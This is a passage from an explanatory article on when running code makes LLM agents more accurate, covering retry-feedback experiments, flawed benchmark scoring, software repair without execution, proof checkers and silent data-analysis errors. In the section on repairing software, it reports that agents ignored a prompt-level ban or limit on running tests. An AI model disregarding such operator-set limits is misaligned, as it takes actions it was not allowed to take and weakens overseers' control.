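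In the first condition, the model received the question and the output contract and had one attempt. The second condition added a metadata card, which listed the dataset's categories, codes and units but not the answer. The other two conditions also included the card but allowed up to three attempts. In one, the model received a short diagnostic message after a failure. In the other, the system resent the original request without the failed program or any sign of the failure.

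The agent retried only if a safety check rejected its program, the program crashed, or the output had the wrong form. Once the output had the right form, the run ended, even when the number was wrong.

| Condition | Attempts | Ran | Exactly correct | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | 78.9% | 27.8% | 35% |
| With metadata | 1 | 76.7% | 51.1% | 67% |
| Metadata and diagnostics | Up to 3 | 100% | 76.7% | 77% |
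| Metadata, blind retries | Up to 3 | 96.7% | 76.7% | 79% |

The metadata card nearly doubled the number of correct answers without making more programs run. It mainly improved the choice of data. Runs that selected the wrong country, age group or other category, all of them silent errors, fell from 39 to 4.

Blind retries and retries with diagnostics each ended with 69 correct answers out of 90. Necula concludes that the diagnostics added nothing detectable beyond the extra attempts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.2 points in favour of blind retries to 13.3 points in favour of diagnostics, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Olausson and colleagues had already compared repair with extra attempts on a matched budget in 2023, although Necula writes that earlier work had compared repair only with a single attempt.

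### Where the 23 additional answers came from

Each condition with retries produced 23 more correct answers than the single attempt with metadata. Retries can't account for all 23, because far fewer retried runs ended correctly.

| Condition | Correct on first attempt | Correct after a retry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, one attempt | 46 | – | 46 |
| Metadata and diagnostics | 55 | 14 | 69 |
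| Metadata, blind retries | 59 | 10 | 69 |

With diagnostics, 14 of the 23 additional answers came from retries and 9 from first attempts. Without diagnostics, 10 of the 23 came from retries and 13 from first attempts. Retries can't explain the answers that came from first attempts. Necula describes all three conditions as starting with the same prompt, so their first attempts should have been about equally good.

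The difference between 46 correct out of 90 and 114 out of 180 may be luck. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Some unnoticed difference between the conditions could also have caused it. In either case, the 25.6-point gain overstates how much the retries helped. A better estimate counts only the failed runs that a retry turned into correct answers, which gives 15.6 points with diagnostics and 11.1 without.

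The exact tie is also partly a coincidence, because the blind condition got four more correct answers from first attempts and four fewer from retries. Only the retries test whether diagnostics help, and there were few of them. With diagnostics, 14 of 20 retried runs ended correctly (70%), compared with 10 of 15 without (67%). With samples this small, the true difference could be about thirty points in either direction. The experiment therefore gives no sign that diagnostics help, but it is only weak evidence that they don't.

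The error messages may have helped runs finish. All 20 runs retried with them eventually produced a usable result, while 2 of the 15 retried without them never did. In both, the safety check rejected the program for importing sys, a standard Python module that Necula's software did not allow. Without the error message, a model could avoid the module only by chance.

That one import also distorts the comparison with the single attempt, because it accounted for 15 of the 21 failed programs in the metadata condition. Ordinary crashes and badly formed outputs fell from 19 without the metadata card to 6 with it, so the metadata might have raised the completion rate if the safety check had been more lenient. If those 15 programs had run and been right as often as the others, the single attempt would have produced about 56 correct answers instead of 46, and the gap to the retry conditions would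 have been about 13 answers. Many of the failures that the retries repaired were probably caused by a rule of the test software rather than by mistakes about statistics.

In both retry conditions, conditional accuracy stayed within two points of its level after the first attempts, much as the simple retry model predicts. The blind condition withheld only the explanation of each failure, so the system still had to run each program in the interpreter to detect whether it had failed.

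### Correct answers that counted as wrong

Necula had run the first three conditions a day earlier with an incomplete output contract. For questions that asked for a ranking of countries, the scoring software looked for each country's code under the key "code", but the contract didn't specify that key. Many programs used "geo" instead, which is a sensible name for a country column. The contract also didn't specify whether to give units as Eurostat codes or in words, so an answer in "CP_MEUR" scored lower than one in "million euro".

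The condition with diagnostics scored 53.3% with that contract and 76.7% with the complete one, a gain of about 23.4 points. The single attempt with metadata gained only 6.7 points and the question-only condition 2.2. When Necula rescored the original outputs and accepted any key for the country code, the diagnostics condition's score rose to 74.4%, so the unstated key accounts for almost all of that condition's gain.

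The missing rule even changed the conclusion about retries. Three attempts with diagnostics had a clear advantage over a single attempt under the complete contract, but under the incomplete one the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Execution feedback could not have made up for the missing rule, because the programs ran and followed every rule the model had received.

Software benchmarks have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name failed. Overall, 59.4% of the reviewed problems had this or another fault, such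 as tests for features that nobody had requested.

### When a message is worth reading

One reason feedback can hurt is anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program stays too close to it. In Verma's experiments, when the model saw its failed program, 33% to 68% of its retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. Verma also tried a placebo, in which the model saw the failed program and was told only that it was wrong. Real test output did not do measurably better than this placebo at any of three model sizes. The harm from anchoring shrank as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters, feedback and blind retries were about equal (81.0% and 82.0%).

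*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested the parts of the message separately in even smaller models. It used 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed, with four new attempts per case. Blind retries solved 26 cases. When the model saw only its failed code, it solved 8, and when it also saw facts from the test run, it solved 26. In these models, the test results offset the harm of seeing the old program but gave no advantage over starting again.

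Larger models seem to make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five attempts with error messages and five independent attempts on 164 Python problems. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, solved 93.3% with messages and 90.9% without, and the attempts with messages used less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Another model also did better with messages, a third did equally well either way, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because the attempts with messages used each model's most probable output, while the independent ones included random variation. The largest difference was also only about six problems.

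What the message contains matters as well. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, treat this as a question of information. If a mistake is equally likely to be on any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A message that says only that a test failed provides at most one bit. Writing L for the faulty line and I(L; x) for the information that x provides about it, they derive

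I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

where the verdict is pass or fail, the output is what the program returned, and the trace is a record of its variables as it ran. A crash usually points to a line near the mistake. A wrong result may come from anywhere in the program. The inequality limits what the model could learn, and a model may still fail to use a long trace.

The paper tested this on 1,014 cases from a benchmark of practical Python tasks, all of which a model had failed to solve in six attempts with ordinary error messages. Six fresh attempts without feedback solved 227 cases (22.4%). Attempts with traces, which showed the variables' values beside each line, solved 299 (29.5%), although the paper's abstract gives 26.7%. The advantage was greatest for the largest model, which solved 58 cases with traces and 34 with fresh attempts. On competition problems, where the difficulty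 is often in finding the right method, traces solved 22 of 449 cases and fresh attempts solved 29, a difference that could be due to chance. A trace can show where a calculation went wrong, but it helps less when the model has chosen the wrong method.

Models can also learn to use feedback. *RLEF* (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B three answers to each competition problem. The model solved 26.2% of problems with independent answers and 27.4% with feedback, so the messages made little difference. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final programs, it solved 30.3% with independent answers and 40.1% with feedback. It repaired far fewer errors when the messages came from unrelated problems, so the content of the messages was helping as well as the extra attempts. Results from very small models, or from models without this training, may be a poor guide to a current agent trained to work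 with an interpreter.

### Repairing software without running it

The Eurostat experiment let the model run code in every condition and tested whether it should see the errors. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents that repair software need to run code at all. They tested three agents on 200 problems from two versions of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model.

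Every agent attempted every problem under each of five rules, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The rules forbade running tests and project programs, allowed one run, allowed three runs, asked the agent to consider the cost, or set no limit. An agent that was not allowed to run anything could still search the project, read files and revise its work, so it was not limited to a single pass. It could also deliver a patch (a set of changes to the code) without testing it.

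| Agent | Problems | No runs | One run | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Lite | 63% | 61% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| Codex | Lite | 74% | 68% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| OpenCode | Lite | 7% | 14% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 17% | 14% |

Allowing unlimited runs instead of forbidding them raised the share of problems the two commercial agents solved by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. None of the differences between the two conditions was statistically significant, but with 100 problems per row, a test can easily miss a real difference of several points. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within five points and could show this in only one of the six rows.

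Pooling the commercial agents' results gives a somewhat firmer answer. In 21 of the 400 pairs of attempts, only the attempt with unlimited runs succeeded, and in 16, only the attempt without runs did. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the average benefit would be about −2 to +4 percentage points. Both agents worked on the same problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A big average benefit is unlikely for these agents on these problems, but a small one is quite possible.

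The ban was mostly an instruction in the prompt, and some agents ignored it. Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per problem, though fewer than half of those attempts gave it a usable result. When the researchers blocked the commands in software on the Verified problems, Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% with unlimited runs, so the stricter ban made little difference.

Forbidding code execution cut Claude Code's token use by 56% to 62% and its time by about half, but it cut Codex's token use by only 1% to 13%. A company that doesn't run the code also doesn't have to maintain a working test environment for every project. Whether these savings justify losing a few repairs depends on how valuable each repair is. For important software, three or four more repairs per hundred could easily be worth the cost.

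A milder experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions about writing new test files, so agents could still run existing tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 of 500 problems, as many as before, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write tests, it read 49% fewer tokens and solved 13 fewer problems, a loss that could be due to chance.

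The agents' own checks were also poor at detecting bad repairs. Lin and colleagues looked at problems on which an agent had tested its patch but failed the official tests both with and without runs. At least one of the agent's own tests had passed in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex, though other checks may have failed. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree about how many such problems there were.

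Some of those rejections may have been unfair, because half of the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the flawed tests. Memory may also have affected the results, because OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. An agent that remembers a repair has less need to test it, so the experiment may underestimate the value of running code on unfamiliar software.

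Lin and colleagues answer that OpenCode showed the same small difference, even though its model's training data ended before SWE-bench Verified was released. This is only partly reassuring, because Verified is a subset of an older benchmark built from fixes that were already public. Newer models may also behave differently. OpenAI reports that the leading models' success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

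### When test output fills the context

OpenCode did best with a budget of one code run, and a large part of the difference was that it returned fewer empty patches. With one run, it produced a non-empty patch for 74 of 100 Lite problems and 76 of 100 Verified problems. With unlimited runs, those numbers fell to 50 and 56.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to context crowding. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, which was about 65,000 tokens for OpenCode's model. Test logs can be very long, and as they accumulate, they leave less room for the problem description, the source code and the patch the agent still has to write. This explanation fits OpenCode's results on the problems it failed under both rules, where it edited a correct file 54% of the time without runs but only 33% with unlimited runs.

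However, the one-run limit was only an instruction, and OpenCode did not follow it. With the limit, it ran about 13 tests per Lite problem and 11 per Verified problem, compared with about 11 on both sets without it, and it read at least as much text. Forbidding runs should have reduced the crowding most, yet OpenCode then solved only 7% and 13% of the problems, about the same as with unlimited runs. The wording of the instruction may have mattered more than the amount of test output, perhaps by prompting the model to start editing sooner. To test the crowding explanation, researchers would need to enforce the limit in software, or keep the number of runs the same and shorten the logs.

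## When does running code make answers more accurate, and when less?

Feedback improves an answer only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and some kinds do this much better than others. In the software-repair experiments, agents' own tests often passed on patches that failed the official tests.

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. An interpreter runs it on 5 and 3 without an error. A test that checks for 5 on that input also passes, but a test on 3 and 5 fails. A proof checker would reject any proof that the function is correct, because the proof would have to cover every pair of numbers. But if the programmer had carelessly specified only that "the function returns one of the two numbers", the faulty function would meet that specification.

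The retry model can estimate the effect of stricter feedback. In the earlier example, an attempt crashed half the time, gave a wrong answer 30% of the time and a right one 20% of the time. If tests catch half of the wrong programs, those become failed attempts that the agent can repeat. A proof checker catches all of them, at least relative to the stated claim. With three attempts per task, the results are:

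| Feedback | Delivered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program ran | 87.5% | 35% | 52.5% |
| Tests that catch half of the wrong programs | 73% | 41% | 31% |
| Proof checker | 49% | 49% | 0% |

Stricter feedback lowers the completion rate but raises overall accuracy, because the agent tries again instead of submitting a wrong answer. With unlimited attempts, accuracy would reach 40%, 57% and 100%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the model can write a proof as easily as a program, which is usually far from true.

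### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again.

Long runs become practical when software checks each step and rejects the wrong ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Readers can trust the result without reading those lines if they trust Lean and check that the final statement and its definitions match Fermat's claim that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n above 2.

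Claims about software are harder to state. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible eight-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need almost 600 years to test them all.

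According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic's method turned existing fuzz tests into formal claims, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. The program has 18,000 processor instructions, and the proofs are about 600,000 lines long, written in Rocq, a system similar to Lean. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

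According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is limited to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). They mostly don't establish that the library computes the right result. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could satisfy a no-crash claim, unless an assertion compared its output with the original. OpenNET reports that for one piece of software, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, the team also proved that the code follows the published standard for that format.

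So someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. In their example, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software package and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but a run like that doesn't establish that the code is correct. They write for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But the Lean translations described earlier also support it, since many of those that Lean accepted were unfaithful to the textbook.

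### Letting a program do the repetitive work

Most agents have no proof checker, but code can still make them more accurate by handling steps that a model carries out unreliably. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. In one task, the agent has to find the earliest hour when four colleagues are all free, book the smallest room that holds them, add the meeting to everyone's calendar and set up a group chat. An attempt succeeded only if the database ended up in exactly the expected state.

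In both conditions, the agent worked in a loop and had the same tools, such as one that looks up a colleague's schedule. In the second condition, called E-Bench-Code, it could also write Python programs that called those tools. This comparison isolates the effect of code better than one between a single pass and an agent that has both a loop and an interpreter.

All 11 models solved more tasks with code than without it, with the average per attempt rising from 54.6% to 63.9%. The table shows five of the models.

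| Model | Per attempt, without code | Per attempt, with code | All three tries, without code | All three tries, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 81.1% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 77.2% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | 62.5% | 22.0% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 25.4% |

The average number of tool calls per task fell from 60.4 to 15.9. This overstates the reduction in work, because a program that looks up a hundred songs in a loop counts as one call. But the model no longer has to write each request and keep track of each reply, which reduced the cost of a task with Claude Opus 4.8 from $3.40 to $0.83.

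Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries but only 68.7% every time, so on about a quarter of the tasks, a user who runs the agent once may or may not get the right result. Running code doesn't always make results more consistent. On a smaller set of 265 tasks, Seed 2.1 Pro's average rose by two points with code, but the share it solved on all three tries fell from 33.2% to 27.9%.

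Zheng and colleagues conclude that code helps with computation more than with reasoning. The gain was 10.6 points on tasks that involve filtering by several conditions and 7.6 on tasks that depend on an exact threshold or ranking. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and many tasks belong to both groups, so I wouldn't rely on it much.

One failed run shows a kind of mistake that execution feedback doesn't catch. The task was to star a friend in the game. The agent first set the star on the wrong side of the friendship record, then set it on the right side, but never removed the first star. The database accepted both changes, so the agent got no error message.

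### Better answers with weaker arguments

In mathematics, models with an interpreter can give more right answers but worse explanations. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with an interpreter. Most of the gain came from o4-mini, which rose from 45.1% to 64.4%, and Claude Opus 4, which rose from 28.0% to 40.5%. The other five models changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 points.

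With the interpreter, the written solutions got slightly worse on average. They left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% without it, and a model trained to check individual steps scored them lower. Arithmetic mistakes became rarer, but unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions became more common.

Both results can hold because the accuracy score depends only on the final answer. If a problem asks for the smallest n, counting from 0, for which n² + n + 41 is not prime, a short loop finds n = 40, where the formula gives 41². That settles the question, since the loop has tried every smaller value. If the problem instead asks whether the formula always gives a prime, a loop over the first 40 values wrongly suggests that it does. Many competition problems fall between these two cases. A numerical search for the minimum of an expression may well find the right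 number, and so get full marks, without showing why nothing lower exists.

It is unclear how much worse the arguments became. When GPT-5 compared solutions in pairs, it chose the one written without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average, but for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most, it more often chose the one written with it. The step scores cover only problems with a correct final answer, so if code let a model solve harder problems, part of the drop could come from the harder mix of problems. The researchers also read 70 solutions and found that computation had replaced reasoning in 54.3% of them, but they had picked those solutions because they looked suspicious.

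Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to treat code output only as a hint. Its arguments improved a little, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it reached without an interpreter. The drop is small enough to be chance, though it would make sense if some of the right answers had come from shortcuts. Such shortcuts may not matter to someone who only needs the number, but they should matter to a student who wants to learn the method, or to anyone who reads the explanation to judge whether the number is right.

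### Errors that build up over steps

An agent makes more decisions than a model that answers once, and any of them can be wrong. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared three designs for static analysis, the examination of a program's code without running it. A typical request is to trace how a user's input reaches a database. The tool Joern can answer such requests, but only if they are written in its own little-known query language.

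In the first design, the model wrote the query. In the second, it filled in a short form, with fields such as the start and end points, and ordinary software turned the form into a query. The third was an agent that could call five analysis tools over up to ten steps. Each design attempted 20 tasks three times.

| Design | Qwen 2.5 72B: finished | Right | Qwen 2.5 7B: finished | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
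| Model writes the query | 98.3% | 43.3% | 100% | 31.7% |
| Model fills in a form | 100% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Agent with tools | 90.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 15.0% |

Comparing the three designs tests how much of the work to leave to the model, not whether running code helps, because all three ran queries and allowed retries after an error.

Narasimhan suggests that the agent's errors compound. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and a wrong step ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. Four steps at 90% give 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The larger model took 4.8 steps on average, which would give about 60% at the same 90%. The observed 25% would require a per-step accuracy of only about 75%. That is possible, but the formula leaves out the agent's ability to notice a bad result and go back.

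The agent also sometimes reasoned wrongly from a long list of partly relevant results, and in 8 of 60 runs it reached the step limit without an answer. Sometimes it found the right result but garbled it in the final text. Allowing partial overlap raised its score from 25.0% to 35.0%, still the lowest of the three.

The smaller model finished far fewer tasks when it filled in the form than when it wrote queries, because many of its forms were invalid. But 54% of the results it delivered with the form were right, compared with 32% with queries. The strict form rejected some requests that would otherwise have run and returned something wrong.

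This setting favours the form because there were only 20 tasks and the software that translated the forms covered all of them. A question that didn't fit the form would need new code. The models were from 2024, and agents with newer ones may recover better from a bad step. The result is still a good reason to restrict the model's choices when the possible questions are known in advance.

### Right results that never reach the answer

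An agent can also compute the right value and then answer with something else. Long outputs can take up too much of a model's context, so many agent systems save them to a file and let the agent open the parts it needs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy, using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. The test had 158 multiple-choice questions, most of them about a numerical value such as pH.

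PHREEQC writes a report, and the agent can also have it write chosen values to a second file with more digits. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, truncated the value instead of rounding it, and chose 2.750, one of the wrong options.

Because the simulator always gives the same output for the same input, the researchers could rerun all the agents' 11,007 simulations and find where answers went wrong. They split success into three stages: whether a simulation produced the right value, whether the agent saw that value, and whether it answered with it. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2. Each stage includes only the runs that passed the previous one.

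| How the agent got the report | Computed it | Saw it | Answered with it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| In a file | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| In a file, with a reminder to round | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| In a file, told to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

Multiplying the percentages for the three stages gives 60% for the first row and 47% for the second. The simulations were about equally good in both cases, so nearly all of the loss came after the simulation stage. The accuracy column is higher because it includes lucky guesses, and it also covers 21 questions without a numerical answer.

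A second experiment supports this. The researchers stopped GPT-5.2 right after its first successful simulation and continued from that point with the report either in the conversation or in a file. The model answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with it in a file.

Naming the right file helped, but reminding the agent to round didn't, even though rounding looked like the problem. Models also differed a lot. GPT-5.1 lost 11.3 points when the report was in a file, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models had no clear net loss. GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of its runs, but its simulations were right more often in that condition, which masked the loss from skipping. When told to use the report, it gained about eight points.

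The wrong options usually differed from the right one only in the last digit, and for many purposes a pH of 2.750 is as good as 2.751. But GPT-5.1 would still have lost 8.5 points even if every truncated value had counted as correct. Sometimes the agent's own file contained a different quantity, and the agent used that for its answer.

### Choosing between code and prose

Some questions are easier to answer without code. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 14 kinds of task that code can solve in principle. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates when it had to answer in prose, when it had to write a program, and when it could choose whether to use OpenAI's Code Interpreter.

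| Task | Prose | Program | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Planning a path | 44% | 71% | 54% |
| Making 24 from given numbers | 23% | 5% | 18% |
| Questions about dates | 88% | 64% | 76% |

Code is ideal for multiplication because the program is one line and the only difficulty is the arithmetic. Questions about dates depend on understanding a short story, and the researchers think writing code restricted the model's reasoning on these questions.

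The result for making 24 is stranger, because a program can try every combination. When told to write code, GPT-4o often wrote programs that tried only a few guesses, much as it would in prose. With a prompt from the AutoGen framework, the same model reached 88% accuracy. Accuracy therefore depends less on whether the answer comes from code than on whether the code does the hard part of the problem.

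GPT-4o also chose badly between code and prose when it could use either. It multiplied small numbers correctly in prose and used code for very large ones, but it often multiplied medium-sized numbers in prose and got the wrong answer. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, began using code at smaller sizes and got all of the multiplications right.

GPT-4o had its best average over all tasks, 88.2, when it answered both in prose and with a program and then combined the two answers. It scored 79.9 with prose alone and 80.3 with programs alone. On this scale, 100 means matching the best method on every task. o1-preview, a stronger model tested on five of the tasks, did better with programs alone (93.3) than with the combination (90.2).

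Newer models use code more readily (Claude Opus 4.8 used it consistently on 99% of E-Bench-Code tasks), but the benefit still varies with the kind of problem. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) made models think for longer by inserting words such as "wait" before they finished. This helped with mathematics, ordering and optimisation, but results were mixed for spatial, logical and search problems. They also found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results and abandoned approaches that weren't working. When they trained three models on examples of this behaviour, two improved and one got worse.

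### When to expect a gain

A rough formula helps to predict whether an interpreter will pay off. Let u be the share of tasks for which the model picks the right thing to compute, e the share of those that it computes without a mistake, and d the share of those for which the result reaches the answer intact. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

accuracy = u × e × d

An interpreter mostly raises e. If u is 90%, d is 100% and the model gets only 40% of its calculations right in prose, accuracy is 36%, and flawless execution would raise it to 90%. If the model already gets 95% of its calculations right, accuracy is 85.5%, and flawless execution would add only 4.5 points. If writing code also lowers u from 90% to 85%, as it may have done for the date questions, accuracy ends up at 85%, slightly lower than without the interpreter.

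Running code is therefore likely to improve accuracy a lot when the model can choose the right method but has to apply it many times or to large numbers, as in multiplication or the searches in E-Bench. A large gain is also likely when the agent needs data it can get only by running code. Tests or a proof checker add to the gain because they can lead the agent to correct a poor choice of method, which also raises u. With only an interpreter, code that uses a poor method usually runs without an error that would prompt a correction.

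Running code probably improves accuracy less when a task needs a long chain of decisions with no checks between them, or when the agent has to find its own earlier result among many files. GPT-4o's lower score with Code Interpreter on DSBench might be an example, unless a few large workbooks caused it.

The Greek unemployment question requires both arithmetic and looking up data in a table. Any current model can subtract 8.0 from 12.775 without help, so the interpreter barely helps with the arithmetic. It helps by giving the agent access to the table, but the agent still has to choose the right row.

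## Why can a program that runs still give a wrong answer?

An interpreter stops a program that refers to a missing column or tries to add a number to a word. But it does not receive the user's question, so it also runs valid code that answers a different one. Most analyses involve several choices that can lead to this error.

### Choices that no interpreter checks

The agent first has to choose a source. A folder may hold both the first release of a table and a later revision, with the same columns and nearly the same values, and a program meant for one will run on the other. The agent then has to select rows. In the Greek example it picked the wrong age group, and it could also have picked the wrong year, because the table has rows for other age groups and other years.

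A program can also run but give a wrong answer if it uses a column that measures the wrong thing. Necula warns of programs that use the total population instead of the labour force, an index instead of a rate, or nominal GDP instead of real GDP. If an economy produces 1% more than last year and its prices rise by 3%, real GDP grows by 1% and nominal GDP by about 4%, both of which are believable growth rates.

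A wrong statistic can be just as hard to notice. Suppose one region has a labour force of 100,000 and an unemployment rate of 20%, and another has 900,000 and 10%. A program that averages the two rates returns 15%, but 11% of the combined labour force is unemployed. A program can also use the wrong unit, such as reporting a percentage where the question asks for percentage points.

Finally, the agent chooses the form of the output. It may subtract the women's rate from the men's and report −4.8, or sort a ranking from lowest to highest. Both results satisfy an output contract that requires only a number or a list. Once Necula's agent had the metadata card, results with the wrong shape or unit became its most common silent errors.

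Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give an example that combines several of these choices. An analyst wants to know which region earned the most per active customer in the previous quarter, not counting trial accounts. A program could total the revenue instead of averaging it, leave the trial accounts in, or use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter. It could also group customers by sales office, or match two tables by customer name when only the customer number is reliable. With invented figures, two of these mistakes look like this:

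| Calculation | North | South | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per active customer, without trials | $1,000 / 10 = $100 | $2,400 / 30 = $80 | North |
| Total revenue | $1,000 | $2,400 | South |
| Revenue per customer, with trials | $1,000 / 25 = $40 | $2,400 / 35 = $69 | South |

All three programs return the name of a real region. The two wrong ones also agree with each other, although they made different mistakes.

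Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries for 100 questions under three different prompts. Depending on the prompt, 82 to 84 of the queries ran, but only 20 to 24 returned the right result. They also compared the operations in each query with those in a reference query. With the simplest prompt, 11 of the 20 right results came from queries that failed this comparison. A query with a mistake can still return the right result if the mistake doesn't matter for the current data. For example, failing to exclude trial accounts has no effect if there are none in the database. The comparison is only a rough check, since 30 of the 39 queries that passed it returned a wrong result.

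Some choices in an analysis have more than one defensible option. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently tested six hypotheses about trading in a large stock fund. Their estimates differed mostly because of a few choices of method, and a single choice could explain nearly all of the variation. Agents that made the same choice got similar results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that agents used different regression methods, included different numbers of control variables and combined data from different periods in different ways. A user who receives one estimate can't tell from the number which options the agent chose.

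### What the DS-STAR audit found

Yan and colleagues found 405 silent errors in their DS-STAR audit, which made up 69.8% of the runs that scored zero. They sorted these errors into five categories by main cause. The most common was a wrong scope or selection, which affected 17.6% of the results the agent delivered. Wrong data transformations, such as faulty joins, affected 12.4%. The other three categories (wrong calculations, wrong outputs, and fabricated or unsupported data) together affected about 12%. So roughly 70% of the silent errors arose in selecting or transforming data.

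The audit covered only runs that scored zero. Results that were partly wrong but earned partial credit are not among the 405, so the number of flawed results was probably higher.

In one of the audited tasks, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired every row of the first with every row of the second, producing 25 rows. Every individual value is genuine, but only 5 of the 25 rows put entries of the same rank next to each other.

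A person who expects five rows will notice the mistake at once, but a later step in the program may not reveal it. Each entry now appears five times, so the average of a column is still correct, but its sum is five times too large. RADAR, Yan and colleagues' system, rejects a merge like this before it runs.

Another agent lost a whole year of data through an inner join, which combines two tables and keeps only the rows with a match in both. In an invented example, the gap between two unemployment rates is 8, 7, 6 and 5 points in 2021 to 2024, an average of 6.5. If the agent uses an inner join to combine this table with one that has no entry for 2021, the 2021 row disappears and the average becomes 6.0, with no blank cell to show that anything is missing. A left join, which keeps every row of the first table, would keep the 2021 row and leave a blank where the second table has no entry.

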